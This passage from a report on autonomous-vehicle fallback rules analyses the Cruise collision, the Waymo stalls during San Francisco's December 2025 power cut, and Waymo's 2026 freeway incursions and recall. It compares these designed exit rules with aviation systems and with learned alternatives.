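Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without at least a decision by remote staff, because it had recently been tracking a pedestrian who was probably hit and then disappeared from its tracking. In Hobbs and colleagues' terms, the stop would then be latched, with a person controlling the release. Even a ten-second dwell time would have kept the car still until remote staff were connected. It is less certain that they would have prevented the pullover, since that depends on how quickly they understood the video.

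California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the second movement. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator, deals mainly with that disclosure and does not assess the cars' safety.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Two years later, the trouble came from a rule that made cars wait for human confirmation. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and wait until someone answers.

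This usually takes little time. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo (2026) later reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, up to about 64, someone had to retrieve the car.

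The fallback kept each car from entering a junction wrongly, but leaving the fallback depended on a service that all the cars shared, and such a service can fall behind suddenly. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. They keep up with 18 requests a minute. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits seven and a half minutes, even though the cars' rule and the workers' average speed haven't changed.

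Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam could require moving the cars in a particular order. A rule that treats each car separately does not provide that order.

The late exits disrupted emergency services, according to the city's records. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

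The hotline, meant as a backup way to get a stuck car moving, failed at the same time as the main exit. Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge in requests for remote help had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

Waymo says it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It made two changes after the power cut:

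- An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark lights rise suddenly.
- Staff can mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

The second change relaxes the exit condition, since a car in a marked region needs a person's confirmation less often. It applies to power cuts that staff have identified. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should also demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake. In February 2026, San Francisco's agencies asked the state to require emergency plans from robotaxi companies, scaled to fleet size and tested in exercises with local authorities.

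### Closures and police control in 2026

In later incidents, cars made the opposite error and continued when they should have held back. The Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November. Another tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones.

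Waymo then paused freeway driving in all its markets. On 20 November it recalled its cars for a software update. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the recall covers closed freeway lanes and junctions where officers direct traffic.

The freeway cases are mainly failures to enter an exceptional behaviour, so they provide little evidence about how well the cars leave one. The problem with hand-directed junctions is more relevant to exits. During the December power cut, police had to direct traffic at some junctions. A car that crosses junctions more readily when the lights are out is less likely to get stuck, but it also gives a remote worker fewer chances to notice an officer signalling it to stop. Hogan does not connect the recall with the December changes, and the two may be unrelated, but the trade-off would exist either way.

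A rule that lets a car wait indefinitely for an answer also depends on the car being able to move afterwards. In July 2026, some Waymo cars idled in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out, and they blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

### What incident reports leave open

The aircraft systems have better records than the robotaxis, but this doesn't show that their rules are better designed. Auto GCAS protects against one danger, which it can compute from a map and the aircraft's motion, and a designed exit rule can cover a danger like this almost completely. A robotaxi may have to recognise a trapped person, a police officer's gesture or a closed lane, and other people react to whatever it does. For an exit rule to work in these situations, its designers have to foresee them and the car has to recognise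 them.

The counts also lack the exposure data needed to calculate rates. Calculating a success rate from the twelve saves would require the number of times Auto GCAS activated or should have activated. Dividing Waymo's 1,593 stops by its 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate either, because some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and the count leaves out waits of less than two minutes.

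Public reports are uneven as well. SFMTA says its staff recorded fewer incidents than happened because they were busy with the emergency, and that it is hard to separate the effects of stuck cars from those of the power cut. A car that ends its fallback at the right moment usually generates no report. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, notes that Waymo's own data show its cars have far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers do. That comparison covers the whole driving system, so it can't be used to judge the exit rules.

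The reports also don't show how a learned exit would have acted. In the Cruise collision, it might have learned to stay stopped after any impact with a person, or to respond to the wheel slip sooner. But if it had relied on the same mistaken diagnosis, it would probably have moved too. Few training examples would have included someone under the car. In tests under distribution shift, learned critics mostly failed by missing dangers.

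A learned exit rule could have weighed the harm of blocking a street against the risk of crossing at the dark traffic lights. But if it had been trained only on ordinary days, it would have learned that answers come quickly and that waiting does little harm, which is much the same assumption Waymo's designers had made.

The ACAS X tests suggest a fairer way to compare designed and learned exits. Engineers ran the new logic on more than 100,000 recorded encounters and compared its alerts with those of TCAS, so both systems faced the same situations and the number of encounters was known. Robotaxi companies could likewise test both kinds of exit on the same recorded emergencies, counting early and late exits separately. They would also need to simulate how people around the car react, because a car that waits longer changes what those people do next.
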